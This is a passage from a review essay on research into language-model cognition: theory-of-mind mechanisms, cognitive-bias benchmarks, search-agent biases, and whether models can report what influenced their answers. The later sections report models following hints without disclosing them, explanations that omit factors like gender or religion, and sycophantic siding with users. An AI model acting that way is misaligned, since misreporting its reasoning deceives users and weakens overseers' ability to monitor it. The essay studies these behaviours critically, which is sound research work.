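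The two separate signals don't necessarily conflict with Sahin and colleagues' general one, because the experiments vary different things. The cup story stays the same while the question changes from what Anna thinks to what is true, so the signals may identify which question the model has to answer. In the truck experiment, the question is always about Alice, and the stories differ in whether she saw the move. Steele and Wen (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, also report that models use the same arrangement for paintings, memories and hypothetical situations, which again suggests a general mechanism.

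The best evidence for a specialised component comes from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI research system ran experiments on a small model, Pythia-1B. A typical prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. Switching off one attention head cut the model's accuracy on questions about people's beliefs from 86% to 34%, but left its accuracy on questions about the facts at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

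These heads do different jobs, but the prompts state James's belief outright, so the head that matters for his belief may just repeat the place named in the prompt. Replacing James with a brochure that wrongly gives the location as Los Angeles would help test this. If switching off the head had the same effect with the brochure, the head would not be specific to beliefs.

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for individual parameters instead of heads. Altering about 0.001% of a model's parameters lowered its score on Kosinski's tasks. For Llama-3-8B, the average fell from 61.7% to 49.0%. These drops are probably overstated, because Wu and colleagues tried about 25 levels of damage and reported the one that lowered each model's score most.

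The damage also made models worse at repeating a passage, and most did worse on a general knowledge test. Wu and colleagues traced this to the way many models represent word order. Jamba, which represents word order differently, did not get worse at the false-belief tasks. So these parameters seem to matter for false-belief tasks because reading any story requires keeping track of where words are.

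Prakash et al., Sahin et al. and Steele et al. all report that models store values separately from the signal that selects among them. Prakash et al. found that this signal tags a particular item, such as the first drink, while Sahin et al. found something closer to "use the old version". Sahin et al. suggest that the two findings are compatible because their signal could select the old or new version before a lookback finds the right word. No one has yet tested both steps in the same experiment.

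### Comparison with the human brain

Brain-imaging researchers also use the photograph task. They have people read stories about false beliefs and outdated photographs, and look for brain regions that are more active during the belief stories. *Taking common ground into account* found such differences in the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain (where the temporal and parietal lobes meet), the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex. Researchers still use this comparison. For example, *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* includes it among its theory-of-mind tasks.

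Many researchers take the extra activity in the right temporoparietal junction as evidence that the brain has specialised machinery for thinking about minds. A rival theory is that this region redirects attention, but *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* explains that this theory predicts no difference between the tasks, since both require shifting attention away from what is currently true.

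Results from the misleading-sign task are more mixed. In two studies that Arora and colleagues review, signs produced about as much activity as photographs in the right parietal region, and less than beliefs. In the left region, signs produced as much activity as beliefs and more than photographs. The left region may therefore respond to any representation that is wrong about the present, mental or not.

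These results don't show that people have special machinery for beliefs and language models don't, because the two methods test for different things. Subtracting activity for photographs from activity for beliefs removes whatever the tasks have in common, so it can't show how much machinery they share. Sahin and colleagues' comparison tests for shared machinery and could miss a smaller part used only for beliefs. A brain or a model could have both the shared machinery and the belief-specific part.

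### Can general machinery track beliefs?

Sahin and colleagues found that the same heads matter for false-belief stories and Python lists. Their results count against the idea that models merely recall false-belief stories, and against a mechanism that serves only beliefs. Models could still be using a more abstract template, such as "if something changes after a record is made, give the old version".

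A model that uses a general mechanism for preserving old values to solve false-belief tasks may still be tracking beliefs. The mechanism could keep a record of what an agent believes, just as people use general memory to keep track of what their friends know.

Beliefs differ from photographs in that they can be updated. Alice's belief changes if she glances back, hears from a friend or works out what must have happened. To answer correctly, a model has to detect such events to determine whether her belief is out of date. Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the end of the prompt, so they could have missed mechanisms that detect these events earlier, while the model processes the text about what Alice saw. Prakash and colleagues' experiment on who can see whom covers part of this step, but the answer is given explicitly in their stories.

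This step may also explain why models have failed when a detail such as a transparent container changes what a character knows. Patching could test this. If adding the "up to date" signal corrected the model's answer, the retrieval mechanism would be working and the model would have misjudged what the character had seen.

The evidence is also narrow. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates and one Python template, and did not test nested beliefs or beliefs that change more than once. They tested two models, with 14 and 27 billion parameters, and required both to answer immediately. A model that reasons at length before answering can write "Alice did not see the truck move" and then use that sentence to answer. It may still use the same heads to write the sentence, but it could also reach the right answer in a way these experiments would not detect.

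## Can a model pass a bias test by recognising the experiment?

Some experiments on human bias are as well known as the Sally-Anne story. A model that recognises one may copy the mistake people usually make and look more biased than it is. It may instead give the correct answer from a textbook, which would hide any bias it has on unfamiliar problems.

### The paired bias score

Bias tests usually use pairs of prompts that differ only in an irrelevant feature. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, generated 30,000 such pairs for 30 biases. In one pair, a marketing manager has to choose how much to allocate to promoting a new service on social media, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. One prompt asks only for the allocation, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

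Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores items from this benchmark by dividing the shift in the answer by the scale's range:

s = k × (T − C) / (n − 1)

C is the mean answer to the control prompt, T is the mean answer to the prompt with the irrelevant feature, and n is the number of options. The value of k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's. If the mean answer rises from 3.0 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale and k is 1, the score is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25.

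Malberg and colleagues instead divide by the larger of the two answers, which makes the same shift 0.33. Under their method, a shift between options 1 and 2 scores 0.50 and a shift between options 6 and 7 scores 0.14, while both score 0.17 under Kraishan's. The two sets of scores therefore can't be compared directly.

Neither score shows which of the two answers is better, since there is no correct advertising budget. *CogBias* avoids this problem by using only tasks whose correct answer researchers can calculate.

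### Linda and Bob

In a famous 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. People tend to choose the second option, although it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

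Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested whether the name "Linda" helps models avoid the conjunction fallacy. They gave nine models 500 new problems testing for the fallacy, each preceded by the Linda problem as a worked example. They then changed "Linda" to "Bob" in the worked example without changing the new problems. All the models did worse, although the logic was the same.

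To check that such a drop isn't due to chance, the researchers counted only the problems on which the change made a difference. If a model solves a problems only with Linda and b problems only with Bob, then

z = (b − a) / √(a + b)

If the name doesn't matter, a and b should be about equal and z should be close to 0. With invented counts of 60 and 20, z would be −4.5, which would almost never happen by chance.

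Jiang and colleagues also found that the models did better when the prompt named the fallacy or explained how to avoid it. The models improved as well when the extra detail in the second option no longer fitted the person's description, as when the researchers changed "participates in cultural preservation organizations" to "learns to play the ukulele" in one problem. So the same kind of detail that misleads people often misled the models, and a reminder of the textbook example helped them avoid the error.

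Jiang and colleagues conclude that most models don't genuinely reason. The result with Bob supports a narrower claim, that a good score on the original Linda problem can overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar ones. It doesn't rule out reasoning, because a student might also find a problem easier after being reminded of a familiar example, and then apply the rule correctly. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

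*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models on problems that are harder to recognise. One new profile describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking and keeps a notebook of the birds he has seen. In one condition, Jhang asked for the probability of each statement in a separate conversation, so the model never saw "drives a long-haul truck" next to "drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club".

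Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at its high reasoning setting) still gave the combined statement a lower probability, on average, than the less likely of its two parts, although individual answers may have broken the rule. When the statements came separately rather than together, both models and GPT-6.1 Sol rated the combined statement 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points higher relative to that part. Seeing the statements side by side probably makes the rule easier to apply, but Jhang points out that the two conditions also differ in how many answers the model gives at once.

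### Naming the experiment

Bose varied recognition more directly in the PsyAgentBench benchmark. Each experiment has a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented content. In the textbook version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, the model has to match lines by length after five scripted participants all give the same wrong answer. The invented version uses strings of symbols instead of lines. For each version, Bose either named the experiment in the prompt or presented it as a routine task.

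The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The human figures are approximate.

| Effect | People | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (share of answers that follow the group) | 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
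| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The framing score is the share of answers choosing a guaranteed outcome over a gamble when the prompt describes the outcomes as gains, minus the share when it describes them as losses. An anchoring score of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and a score of 1 means the estimates move as far as the anchors do. The sunk-cost score is how much the share of answers that continue a failing project rises when the prompt mentions past investment.

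The model conformed and showed a framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment. Without the name, it showed neither effect, whether the content was invented or came from a textbook. Familiar wording therefore doesn't seem to explain its good results on these two tests, although it may have recognised the structure of the invented versions.

Naming the experiment made almost no difference to conformity in two Llama models, which went along with the group in less than 1% of trials in every condition. The other three rows of the table come from gpt-oss-120B alone, so they may not hold for models in general.

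### Why would naming an experiment create a bias?

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it sometimes stated the correct answer and then wrote that it was following the group, so in those cases it evidently hadn't misjudged the lines. One explanation is that it was imitating how people behave in Asch's experiment. Another is that it treated the phrase "conformity experiment" as an instruction to conform.

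Bose suggests giving the model the wrong name for the experiment, such as calling a conformity task an anchoring experiment. If the model still conformed, it would not be responding to the word "conformity". If it stopped, the name would be the likely cause. Bose hasn't yet run this test.

A model might also reproduce the numbers reported in textbooks. If so, the effect should be larger with textbook content. Bose found this for conformity but not for framing, though the framing comparison is weak because it uses only one textbook scenario and one invented one.

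The best evidence of recall comes from Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt named the experiment and also described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, it conformed in 46.2% of the textbook trials but 3.8% of the invented ones. With the same description, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% of the textbook trials and 85.8% of the invented ones. Differences in difficulty may explain part of the contrast, since the Llama models made more mistakes on the symbol task even without a group.

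Naming a test can therefore have opposite effects. Naming the fallacy showed the models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment which mistake to avoid, but in Bose's experiment it may have shown gpt-oss-120B which mistake a participant is supposed to make.

The row of zeros in the sunk-cost result is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompts state that continuing has poor prospects and that stopping is more cost-effective, so a model can answer correctly just by following that advice. An item where the better choice was less obvious would be a stronger test.

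Refusals can also distort a score. In a fifth experiment, where the model divides points between members of two arbitrary groups, gpt-oss-120B refused in 10% to 24% of trials when the prompt gave it no personality. The favouritism score excludes these trials. Bose's program at first recorded the refusals as formatting errors because it didn't recognise their curly apostrophes.

### When is it reasonable to follow an anchor?

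Anchoring appears severe for Bose's invented quantities and absent for real ones. Following the anchor may be rational for the invented quantities, because the model has no other information about them. Testing quantities that the model has some information about would help identify bias, because an irrelevant number should have little effect on those estimates.

Changing the stated source of the anchor also helps. Jhang used 50 factual questions, with anchors at about 1.5 times or two-thirds of the true answer. Some prompts attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator, and others to a reliable reference source. A model has no reason to follow the random number, even if it knows nothing else about the quantity.

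Jhang's score is

AI = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The anchoring score is 0 if the model ignores the anchor and 1 if its estimates differ by the same proportion as the anchors. With random anchors, Qwen3-8B, a small open model answering without reasoning first, averaged 0.946. Rational use of information can't explain this result, because the anchors were random. gpt-oss-120B averaged 0.039, which fits Bose's finding that this model ignores anchors when it knows the answer.

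A low score is still ambiguous when a model can already answer the questions correctly, because, as Jhang notes, such a model can reasonably ignore both kinds of anchor. In a trial run, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions correctly, so Jhang dropped their main anchoring tests.

### Do newer models overcorrect?

Kraishan tested seven models from four developers on 30 of Malberg and colleagues' vignettes, five for each of six biases. Each model answered each prompt ten times. The table shows average scores, where a negative score means the answers moved in the opposite direction to people's.

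| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | Kraishan's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | same direction as people |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | reversed |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | negative in all seven models, not reliable |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | negative in all seven models, not reliable |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | negative in all seven models, not reliable |
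| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | absent |

On a scale from 0% to 100%, the anchoring score corresponds to a shift of about 16 percentage points.

Kraishan suggests, but didn't test, that training models to give rational answers may have pushed them past neutrality. For example, a model that recognises a framing experiment might overcorrect for the frame. If recognition is the cause, the reversal should shrink when the same choice appears in a form the model is less likely to recognise.

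For loss aversion, a negative score might not be an overcorrection, because, as Kraishan points out, someone who cared only about the average payoff would also answer this way. Other causes can reverse a framing effect too. Bose reversed one by describing gpt-oss-120B as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, which changed its score on the named textbook problem from 0.62 to −0.32.

The reversal may also be an artefact of the scoring. In 2024, Malberg and colleagues found a framing effect in the human direction in all 20 of their models, averaging 0.41. Their formula subtracts the answer with the irrelevant feature from the control answer, whereas Kraishan's reverses the subtraction. Kraishan reports applying the benchmark's value of k as specified and doesn't mention changing its sign. If the sign stayed the same, a human-like framing effect would come out negative. Anchoring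 could be an exception, because Malberg and colleagues' full formula can also measure each answer's distance from a reference value. Comparing a few raw answers with their scores would show whether the scoring caused the reversal.

Even if the signs are right, five items per bias is very few. All seven models answered the same five, so their agreement could reflect something peculiar about those vignettes. Results also differed greatly across the five loss-aversion items, which is why the interval for that bias is so wide.

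Kraishan's results on reasoning use only the size of the shift, so a wrong sign wouldn't affect them. Models that reasoned before answering had scores on average 0.031 larger than matched versions that didn't, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias either. According to Kraishan, *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which covers eight biases in 45 models, found that two reasoning models were more resistant than others to framing, but not to the other biases.

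However, the range of reasoning lengths was narrow. Kraishan set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens on average at every limit. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of its answers. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the limits and reasoned longer when they rose, from an average of 437 tokens to 620. The experiment therefore can't show what much longer reasoning would do.

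An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five items. The average reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and wasn't statistically significant.

### A bias that appears when models search

A model may also pass a bias test because the test leaves out the situation where the bias arises. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* tests ten models on questions about invented people and events, such as who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Some documents name Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and others name Maren Morrow. The paper's "anchoring" test measures how much more often a model chooses the wrong answer when a document giving that answer comes first.

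| | Active condition | Passive condition |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A page of search results with short extracts | The full text of the evidence |
| Evidence supplied at the start | One document for each answer, plus an irrelevant one | Three documents for the correct answer and two for the wrong one |
| What the model can do | Make up to three searches or document openings | Answer only |
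| What changes between versions | The order of the two relevant results | Which document comes first, with the rest in a new random order |

In the passive condition, order had no detectable effect on nine of the models. The exception was Qwen3-Next, with an effect of 7.5 percentage points. In the active condition, putting the wrong document first led to more wrong answers in nine models, by 7.6 to 66 points. (The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a reliable estimate.)

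The passive condition gives the model more evidence than the active one, and most of it supports the correct answer, so the difference in results doesn't by itself show that searching brings out a hidden bias. In the active condition, a model that searches once and opens both relevant documents has used up its three steps and has one document on each side. It may then choose the first just to break the tie. The paper therefore treats the comparison as one between two whole situations. Giving the same two documents in full, in either order, to a model that can't search would show more clearly what searching adds.

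A model can score near zero in the passive condition without answering well. GLM-5 declined to choose in 140 of 200 cases with one order and 127 with the other, and these cases count as not choosing the wrong person.

The active score also combines two kinds of mistake, looking at too little evidence and failing to use the evidence found. Claude Opus 5 mostly made the first kind. When the wrong document came first, it never chose the wrong person in the 58 cases where it opened a document supporting the right one, but it chose wrongly 43% of the time when it didn't open one. MiniMax M2.5 often made the second kind, choosing wrongly 66% of the time even after opening such a document.

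The paper's sunk-cost test has no passive version. It gives a model a record of ten unsuccessful search steps, or a record of similar length about irrelevant documents, and measures whether the model then tries a more productive approach. Qwen3-Next did so in 87% of cases after the irrelevant record and 23.5% after the unsuccessful search. Seven other models showed drops of 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

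This is compatible with Bose's finding of no sunk-cost effect, because Bose asked for a decision about a project with plainly poor prospects, while the search agents had to work out for themselves that their approach had failed. It is also doubtful that the agents were reluctant to waste their own effort, since describing the earlier work as someone else's made no detectable difference in a separate comparison. They may simply have continued the existing pattern of searches.

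The confirmation-bias test adds a user's wrong guess to the question and asks the model to check it. The guess cut GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points, mainly because its searches found less evidence for the correct answer. The search tool matches keywords, and the share of Luna's queries containing the wrong name rose from 14% to 79%. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy. The test doesn't show whether the affected models favour a hypothesis once they have it or just trust the user.

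### Can models name the bias in a passage?

Showing that a model can recognise a bias in someone else's writing requires different evidence. *Cognitive Bias Detection Using Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2025) develops prompts for finding biases, such as confirmation bias, in human-written text. A model could do well on this task by matching words, for example by answering "authority bias" whenever a passage quotes an expert. To rule this out, a test needs control passages that contain the same vocabulary but no bias. No published test appears to have a purpose-built set of such controls.

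The closest example is a set of 50 news articles that Fettach and De Bie (2026) used to test six models in *BAIT*. Two trained annotators marked passages likely to trigger any of nine biases in a reader, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. Under their codebook, a word typical of a bias is not enough to mark a passage. For example, an expert's claim counts as a trigger for authority bias only if the expert's standing is used in place of evidence.

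The models had to name the triggers in each article and mark the passages responsible. Fettach and De Bie scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed triggers and false alarms. After seeing ten annotated examples, the models scored 0.64 to 0.69 for naming the triggers, compared with 0.745 when one annotator's labels were scored against the other's. For marking the passages, the best model scored 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the annotators.

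The scores for naming triggers are less impressive than they look. Listing the same four common triggers for every article, without reading any of them, would score 0.59. The annotated examples may have helped partly by showing the models which triggers are common.

With ten examples, the models marked authority bias in an average of 30 articles, compared with 19 in the answer key, and negativity bias in 39, compared with 23. Many of the passages they wrongly marked contained a typical cue. Of the passages that the models marked for authority bias but no annotator marked for any bias, 59% included a term such as "expert" or "study", compared with 26% of random stretches of text of the same length.

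Four of the articles contain no triggers, so they serve as natural controls. In one of them, all six models reported authority bias in a sentence that only cited a health agency for a fact, and negativity bias in a neutral statement of the death toll.

Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models respond to surface cues rather than to what makes a passage manipulative. But the models had only a one-line definition of each bias, while the annotators had the full codebook, which warns that such cues aren't enough. The annotators also applied different thresholds, with one finding negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. Giving the models the codebook would show how many of their false alarms came from not having it.

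A matched control would keep the cue and change only whether the passage has the bias. In one version of an article, an economist predicts that a tax will fail, with no support beyond the economist's reputation. The other version keeps that sentence and adds the data behind the prediction. A model that finds authority bias in both versions is probably reacting to the mention of an economist.

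## Can a model tell what biased its own answer?

A model that can name anchoring in someone else's reasoning may still miss it in its own. To test for self-detection, researchers compare what the model says influenced it with what happens when they add or remove the influence. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a question describes Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The experimenter adds one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and checks both the answer and the explanation:

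| | The model cites the secrecy | The model doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | correct | missed influence |
| The word didn't change the answer | false alarm | correct |

A good test covers both rows, because a model that blamed every unusual detail would never miss an influence.

A model can also fail to report an influence on its answer for either of two reasons. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation, after it has answered. That computation may never use the information about secrecy, or it may use the information without mentioning it, and the transcript looks the same in both cases.

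### Predicting a blind decision

Christian and Mazor's test asks models what they would have decided without knowing a person's race and gender, instead of relying on their explanations. It uses 65 yes/no decisions, such as whether to award a scholarship, in which "yes" always benefits the person. Each decision has eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, for a total of 520 prompts. A ninth version, used to get the blinded answer, leaves out race and gender and calls the person "they".

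The measure of each model's lean towards "yes" is its logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no". The table shows the average distance from the blinded answer, in logits.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 7.25 | 3.81 |

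The fourth row has the largest gaps in the table. They would be close to zero if the models could work out their own blind decisions. In the last row, the researchers put a correctly rewritten case into the conversation and told the model to imagine it had never seen the original. The model's answers were still further from the blinded ones than with no instruction.

The instructions reduced but did not eliminate the average differences between demographic groups. A model can treat groups more equally on average and still be further from its blinded answers, for instance if it overcorrects on some decisions. In the scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits with no instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender.

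A large gap in logits doesn't always mean a different decision. A shift of 3.85 logits raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%, but a 99% chance only to 99.98%. Some of the increase may also come from the question's wording. Asking what the model would have decided "if you didn't know" made it more likely to answer yes, particularly where its blinded answer was no. Perhaps the question implies that the person has been treated unfairly. Adding "Do not discriminate" to the blinded versions would show how much an instruction changes the answer when the prompt contains no race or gender to ignore.

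### What a blinded copy reveals

The models did much better when Christian and Mazor put a blinded copy's "yes" or "no" into the conversation before the final answer. Both models mostly followed the copy. Their final answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they were given no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

This works only if the question to the copy is properly blinded. When GPT-4.1 wrote its own questions to the copy, it never stated the person's race or gender, but it sometimes left in gendered pronouns such as "she". It did so in 18% of cases when asked what it would have decided without knowing this information, and in 33% when told to ignore it.

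Christian and Mazor studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over whether to wash up straight after dinner. Each prompt includes both people's accounts in full, and only the labels change to show which person is the user. The labels moved GPT-4.1's preference by 9.34 logits towards the user. With an instruction not to be sycophantic, the labels instead moved its preference by 5.94 logits towards the other person.

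The blinded copy received the same accounts under labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Qwen's rates were 94% and 89%, which are inconsistent with the paper's overall rate of 85% for Qwen.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they sided with the user despite having access to the unbiased verdict they had given blind. These cases show that ignorance of the blind verdict can't be the whole cause of the bias, but "knowingly" goes further than the evidence. The label identifying the user's side was still in the conversation and could have biased the final answer in the same way as before. When a model overrides its blind verdict, that verdict stays on record, so an auditor can see that the final answer differs from it.

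### Searching for influences a model doesn't mention

Christian and Mazor chose race and gender in advance. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for influences nobody has specified. They call a feature of the input an unverbalized bias if it systematically shifts a model's decisions but the model's reasoning cites it as a justification in at most 30% of the cases where changing it flipped the decision. A bias in this sense may or may not be unfair.

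The program works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests features that might matter, such as an applicant's religion or the formality of their writing.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of a case, one with the feature and one without. A second check removes features whose versions also differ in other ways. This removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The program drops any feature that the tested model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
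4. It tests the remaining features on larger and larger batches, and stops early when the evidence is already strong or a clear result has become very unlikely.

Testing many features would produce some false positives by chance, so the program divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of features. With 50 features, a result would need a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant.

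Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The table lists what the program found.

| Task | Feature favoured but rarely cited | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female candidate | five of the seven |
| Hiring | Name or affiliation associated with Black people | five of the seven |
| Hiring | Spanish language ability | QwQ-32B |
| Loans | Female applicant | five of the seven |
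| Loans | Proficient English | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B and 27B |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B |
| Loans | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Admissions | Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B |
| Admissions | Minority ethnicity | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 |

The effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. About a third have 95% intervals that include zero, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single effect. To check the program, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour certain features, and the program detected 85% of these planted biases.

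Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. In its reasoning, the model called the same debt too risky in one version and acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision differed between versions.

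The model didn't necessarily fail to report an influence in the other 87.6%. The published significance level implies roughly 350 flipped decisions, about 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against, so many of the flips could be chance. In those cases, it would be correct to leave religion out of the explanation. But chance can't easily explain the surplus of about 90 decisions in the minority applicant's favour, and the reasoning mentioned religion in only about 44 of the flipped cases. Even if all 44 belonged to that surplus, the reasoning left out religion in about half of it.

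Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unverbalized biases than most models, and none in admissions, partly because it mentions demographics so often. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. However, the program also counts dismissals as mentions, such as when Grok described these details in loan cases as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If a detail like that had changed the decision, the dismissal would be a false report, which is worse evidence of self-monitoring than silence. A model therefore has to be right about whether a feature mattered, as well as mention it.

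### Hints that change an answer

A simpler test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* how Miles Turpin and colleagues developed this method in 2023 by adding misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave two later reasoning models six kinds of hint and found that their written reasoning usually left out the hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

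Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted it as influential if the model switched to that answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced cases, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended on the type of hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
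| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data label gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition matters because a response can include "the professor says B" without giving that as the reason for choosing B. A second scoring method, which first searched for tell-tale phrases, put acknowledgement of the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%.

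Newer models still follow simple hints, often without disclosing it. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) found this in all eleven models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The rate of undisclosed following ranged from 3 percentage points above the no-hint baseline in gpt-oss-120B to 38 points above it in GPT-5.5.

A model can also mention a hint in its reasoning but not in the reply the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found this in 55.4% of 10,506 influenced cases. The hint was missing from both in only 11.8%. So in most cases the model had at least processed the hint in words, and its omission from the reply doesn't show that the model failed to detect the influence. The reply may also omit the hint because it is short. Young's prompts asked models to select one answer, and gpt-oss-120B never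 mentioned a hint in its replies, though it did in 93% of its reasoning traces.

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning can mislead and needs independent checks. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short account of a complex computation has to leave things out, so an omission may show that the account is incomplete rather than false. They had small models answer each question many times. One model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint in at least one of 16 explanations, but extra attempts hardly raised the chance of mentioning less conspicuous hints.

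That result is less reassuring than it sounds. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 independent explanations would mention it 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a person who read only one would usually not learn about it.

These disclosure rates cover only the top row of the table about Jordan, because the researchers count only cases where the hint changed the answer. A model that always cited the hint as an influence would score 100%. Anyone reading the prompt can also see the professor's opinion and guess that it had an effect, so a correct acknowledgement may come from rereading the prompt rather than from self-monitoring.

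### Do explanations help predict the model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case that models' explanations contain real information about their decisions. A model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

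NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the second model's accuracy without the explanation, and A₁ is its accuracy with the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests some privileged access, though it might also reflect the advantage models have in predicting models similar to themselves, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

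The same method showed that 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was avoiding active intervention. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, so its choice depended on gender, which its explanation had left out.

Explanations help on average but can miss the very influence that a bias test is meant to detect. They can also be useful without being specific to the model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change, and found that larger models did this much better. But an edit that changes the correct answer will change most competent models' predictions, so a model could succeed by understanding the task well. To distinguish task understanding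 from self-knowledge, researchers need to ask the same question about another model.

### Is the self-description about the model?

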